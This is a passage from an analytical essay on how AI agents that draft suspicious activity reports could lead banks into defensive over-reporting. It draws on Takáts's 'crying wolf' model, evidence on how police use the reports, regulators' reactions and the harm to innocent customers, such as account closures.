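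m ≤ [(1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)] × c

In the example, looking into an alert can therefore cost at most 7.2 times as much as reporting it. Suppose looking into an alert costs $50. With reports at $100, any fine between about $76,000 and $820,000 works. With reports at $20, the range shrinks to between about $60,000 and $164,000, so the $500,000 fine is too high. With reports at $5, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank look into alerts is also large enough to make it report everything.

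Agents also make reviews cheaper. If *m* and *c* fall by the same proportion, a workable fine still exists, but it must fall by that proportion too.

Takáts wrote that new technology would probably make reports cheaper and could lead to crying wolf. He proposes charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of about $41 would be enough to stop the weak reports, but the bank would still pay it to file the strong ones. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to discourage needless reports rather than raise revenue. He also proposes a fine-free period for banks with a good reporting record. FinCEN's proposed rule, under which many lapses would no longer lead to formal action, would also reduce the fine a bank can expect.

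A bank's incentive to file depends on how much longer filing takes than not filing. By FinCEN's estimates, an ordinary first report took 20 minutes longer than documenting a decision not to file. Now that the documentation is optional, the difference can be as much as 45 minutes, which discourages defensive reports. An agent that cuts drafting to five minutes would more than reverse that increase.

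Takáts's model assumes that a bank can't report a transaction it hasn't looked into, because the form requires too much detail. That may no longer hold, because an agent can supply the detail without anyone at the bank judging whether the transaction is suspicious. The model could therefore understate the problem.

### Whether banks have cried wolf before

Takáts's evidence comes from the United States. FinCEN's fines for reporting failures rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the yearly increase in banks' SARs was more than twice as large after 2001 as before. But money-laundering prosecutions had peaked in 1999. In 2005, FinCEN worried that institutions were filing to avoid scrutiny "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

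This fits the model but doesn't prove it. The peak came before FinCEN had issued any of those fines, though other penalties were already rising. Prosecutors' priorities may also have changed after the September 2001 attacks.

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) tests this more carefully, comparing Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to file more, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, but the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. So pressure on banks doesn't always lower the quality of reports. This is compatible with the model, in which stronger incentives help until they become excessive, because the inspected banks may have been reporting too little. The study didn't measure the effect of making reports cheaper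 to write.

### How police use the reports

Needless reports do the most harm when investigators read through new filings to find suspects. Even a million extra reports about other people would barely affect an investigator who already has a suspect and searches the database by name, and a weak report on that suspect may even help.

Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, checked 94% of their cases against bank filings last year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026). In nearly 80% of investigations, the main subject had a link to a SAR. That figure doesn't show how often the SAR helped, since people who commit financial crimes are likely to attract reports anyway.

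Far fewer cases begin with a report. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that wants Congress to loosen the Bank Secrecy Act, says 11.7% of IRS investigations started from a SAR. Still, finding new suspects is an important use. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes a survey of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. Over 72% of them had used bank filings in investigations between 2015 and 2018, and those users most often found the filings useful for identifying new subjects.

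All of these figures are based on investigations or investigators. A figure based on the reports themselves is much less favorable. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, says that only 4% of SARs lead to a follow-up by law enforcement, according to The Daily Hodl (2023). Both kinds of figure can be right, because a small share of millions of reports is enough to cover most investigations. The 4% may also be too low, since a bank may not know that an officer has read its report.

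Banks must report large cash transactions whether or not they suspect anything. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counts about 167 million of these reports over ten years. Agencies opened about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's search portal, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). SARs require a judgment by the bank and should be more useful, but if a bank let an agent report every alert, its SARs would become much like the cash reports.

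Nobody knows the equivalent figure for SARs that helped. FinCEN gets little data from law enforcement on how agencies use bank filings or what they achieve, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). GAO has also said there is no consistent method for tracking the results of efforts against illicit finance.

### Early reactions to AI-written reports

The clearest official warning has come from Katie Miller, deputy chief executive of Australia's financial intelligence unit, AUSTRAC. She said the agency didn't want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports that are full of data but have little intelligence value. She also suspected that some banks file in bulk to avoid penalties, as they do in Takáts's model. According to industry sources cited in The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*, AUSTRAC officials met several banks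 to urge more careful use of AI and privately reprimanded a major one.

AUSTRAC wants some firms to file more reports. In a letter to wealth managers, it complained that 98% of them had filed none in 2025. A drafting agent could be useful at a firm that never files, though it could be harmful at a bank that already files too many reports.

Avalon Ingram, an executive at the payments network SWIFT, gave a more favourable view at a webinar covered by O'Donoghue (2025). Ingram said regulators were "applauding" reports that banks had written with language models, because the information was more accurate and the narratives gave better context. Ingram was passing on what regulators had told banks, and a company that sells compliance technology co-hosted the event.

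Richards, by contrast, thinks agents will guarantee more SARs, but "not necessarily better" ones. Butler expects the surge over the next two to four years, as teams go from handling a few cases a week to dozens. None of these people gives figures comparing AI-written reports with other reports.

### How agents could reduce the noise

In Takáts's model, banks file weak reports partly because reports are cheap to write and partly because banks are unsure which cases involve laundering. An agent that investigates better would reduce that doubt. If the signs in the example were right 98% of the time instead of 90%, the expected fine for not reporting a weak case would fall from $61 to about $11. Even at $20 a report, the bank would then file only on the 116 strong cases, 98 of which would involve laundering.

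For the student with 41 senders, a better investigation might mean checking whether the foreign payee is a hostel. An investigator with a long queue may find it easier to report her than to rule out the innocent explanation. An agent could check in seconds. But the benchmark results for level-one reviews give little reason to assume 98%, and an agent that writes quickly but investigates poorly would make things worse.

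Agents might also help banks include more information in their reports. In the model, a report is only a yes or no, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. In a good narrative, the bank can explain that the student's case rests on 41 payments and three linked accounts, and that nobody has yet asked her for an explanation. The police could then put stronger cases first. The bank would have little reason to exaggerate, unless it feared that a regulator would later criticise it for ranking a serious case too low.

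SARs could be much better. A former IRS agent recalls in Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* that many rested largely on cash activity and thresholds. But a thin report can be improved without making it longer. In *Submitting a SAR* (2025), the UK's National Crime Agency limits the main free-text field to 8,000 characters and asks for only the key information in plain English. An agent that lists every transaction would go against that advice.

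Police can also use AI, which should help them find good reports among bad ones. AUSTRAC already uses language models to analyse the reports it receives. In the model, though, cheaper investigations also increase the chance that police discover unreported laundering, which gives banks more reason to file defensively. If investigation costs halved in the example, the police would uncover 2% of unreported laundering instead of 1%. The expected fine for a weak case would rise to $122, and the bank would report everything even at $100 a report.

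The number of SARs filed doesn't show whether agents help. Suppose a bank's SARs double from 1,000 to 2,000 after it installs an agent, and the number that police use rises from 40 to 60. Police now use 20 more reports, but the share they use has fallen from 4% to 3%. That is probably a gain if police find reports by searching, but may be a loss if they have to read all 2,000.

To measure this, FinCEN would need to know which reports an agent drafted and which ones law enforcement opened, relied on or discarded. A box on the SAR form could record the first, but agencies would have to track the second, which they mostly don't do now. A bank could start sooner with a smaller blind trial, in which its investigators, some with an agent and some without, decide whether to file and write the reports, and police officers grade them. Counting the reports from each group would show whether the agent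 led to more filing, and the grades would show whether the extra reports were any good. Gara and colleagues had data on the number and quality of reports in Italy, so this kind of comparison is possible.

### The customer who can't correct the record

Takáts's model includes the costs to the bank and the police, and the harm from laundering, but not the harm to innocent customers. He mentions that a false report once named Bob Dole, a former US Senate majority leader, but in the model, reporting 900 innocent people instead of 90 matters only because it wastes effort and hides the guilty. Including the harm to those people would strengthen the case for a fee.

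Customers don't know about the reports filed on them, so they can't point out mistakes. A US bank can file a corrected report, but only if someone at the bank notices the error. Butler says corrected and amended SARs add about 5% to the official count. Under British guidance, a firm should file again if new information strengthens its suspicion, but the National Crime Agency tells firms not to if the information weakens or removes it. If a British bank reported the student and she later produced the hostel bill, the original report would stay searchable for six years without the bill.

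Officers may never look at that report, since the agency receives more than 850,000 a year and can't promise to review any particular one. But many people could look at it, and access isn't always tightly controlled. In February 2026 the US Treasury's inspector general found several deficiencies in how FinCEN grants other agencies bulk access to bank filings, according to Orrick's *Treasury’s OIG reports on FinCEN BSA data management compliance* (2026).

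### Who loses an account

An innocent customer's most immediate danger is probably losing the account. US law doesn't require a bank to close an account after filing a SAR, and British guidance leaves the choice to the firm. But several SARs on one customer often lead to closure, according to The New York Times' *Why banks are suddenly closing down customer accounts* (2023), which examined over 500 cases of banks dropping customers. It also found that banks don't track how often they get these decisions wrong.

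Two of the cases it reported resemble the student's. A man who had lived lawfully in the US since 2013 regularly received money from his family in Pakistan. Chase closed his account and later told the newspaper it couldn't confirm that he had done anything wrong, according to The Daily Hodl. Another customer's parents had wired him about $1,500 a month from Nigeria to help with rent while he waited for work papers. Chase closed his accounts too, after almost ten years. He told the newspaper that the bank knew about his studies, work and family, according to Best Life. Outsiders can't tell whether a SAR played a part in either case.

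Many customers have complained about the same lack of explanation. A Senate Banking Committee analysis found hundreds of complaints that mentioned poor communication about account closures, and 451 about improper closures by one financial technology firm, Chime. Some of these closures may have been justified, and the complaints don't show how many followed a SAR. The Cato Institute's *Understanding Debanking* attributes most closures to government pressure, but it relies on public evidence, which doesn't include SARs.

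The two newspaper cases suggest that people with family abroad face a higher risk, though two cases can't establish a rate. Regular foreign transfers could raise the risk by triggering more alerts. Suppose one in 200 innocent customers triggers an alert each year, but one in 50 of those who regularly receive foreign transfers does. If the bank reports a tenth of these alerts, it reports 5 in every 10,000 of the first group and 20 of the second. If AI drafting leads it to report every alert, it reports 50 and 200. The second group is still four times as likely to be reported, but the gap has grown from 15 people per 10,000 to 150.

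Wealth may also affect which customers lose their accounts. The American Banker opinion article *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* argues that recent guidance on repeated SARs will push banks to act on a report rather than keep filing. It predicts that ordinary customers will lose accounts first. Nearly all the activity in a money mule's account may look suspicious, whereas a wealthy client brings in more revenue and mixes questionable payments with many legitimate ones. The article gives no figures on account closures, and SAR secrecy makes them hard for outsiders to collect.

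Agents could make unequal treatment worse by learning from past reports. Suppose an agent treats an earlier SAR on the student as evidence against her. Her next unusual deposit leads to a second SAR, which costs the bank almost nothing to write, and the bank closes her account because of it. Neither report required proof that she had done anything wrong. The National Crime Agency warns firms that "suspicion should not be inherited" from a police inquiry or court order. A bank could apply the same principle to its own old reports by making the agent justify each new one with new facts.

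An agent could also protect customers like the man whose parents paid his rent. It can read ten years of records before anyone decides, and notice that the same people have sent similar payments every month. To check for bias, a bank can rerun old cases with only the customer's surname changed. Changing the country of a transfer is a less clear test because the country may be a legitimate sign of risk.

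Banks in the US now have more reason to care about wrongful closures. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Trump Administration's Debanking Initiative* (2025), the administration told federal regulators to look for policies that could have led banks to drop customers improperly, and the possible penalties include fines. This makes it riskier to close an account but no riskier to file a SAR, so a cautious bank might keep the student as a customer and go on reporting her. A blind review of a random sample of closed accounts would show the bank how often it is wrong, and the bank could offer customers their accounts back where the suspicion doesn't hold up.
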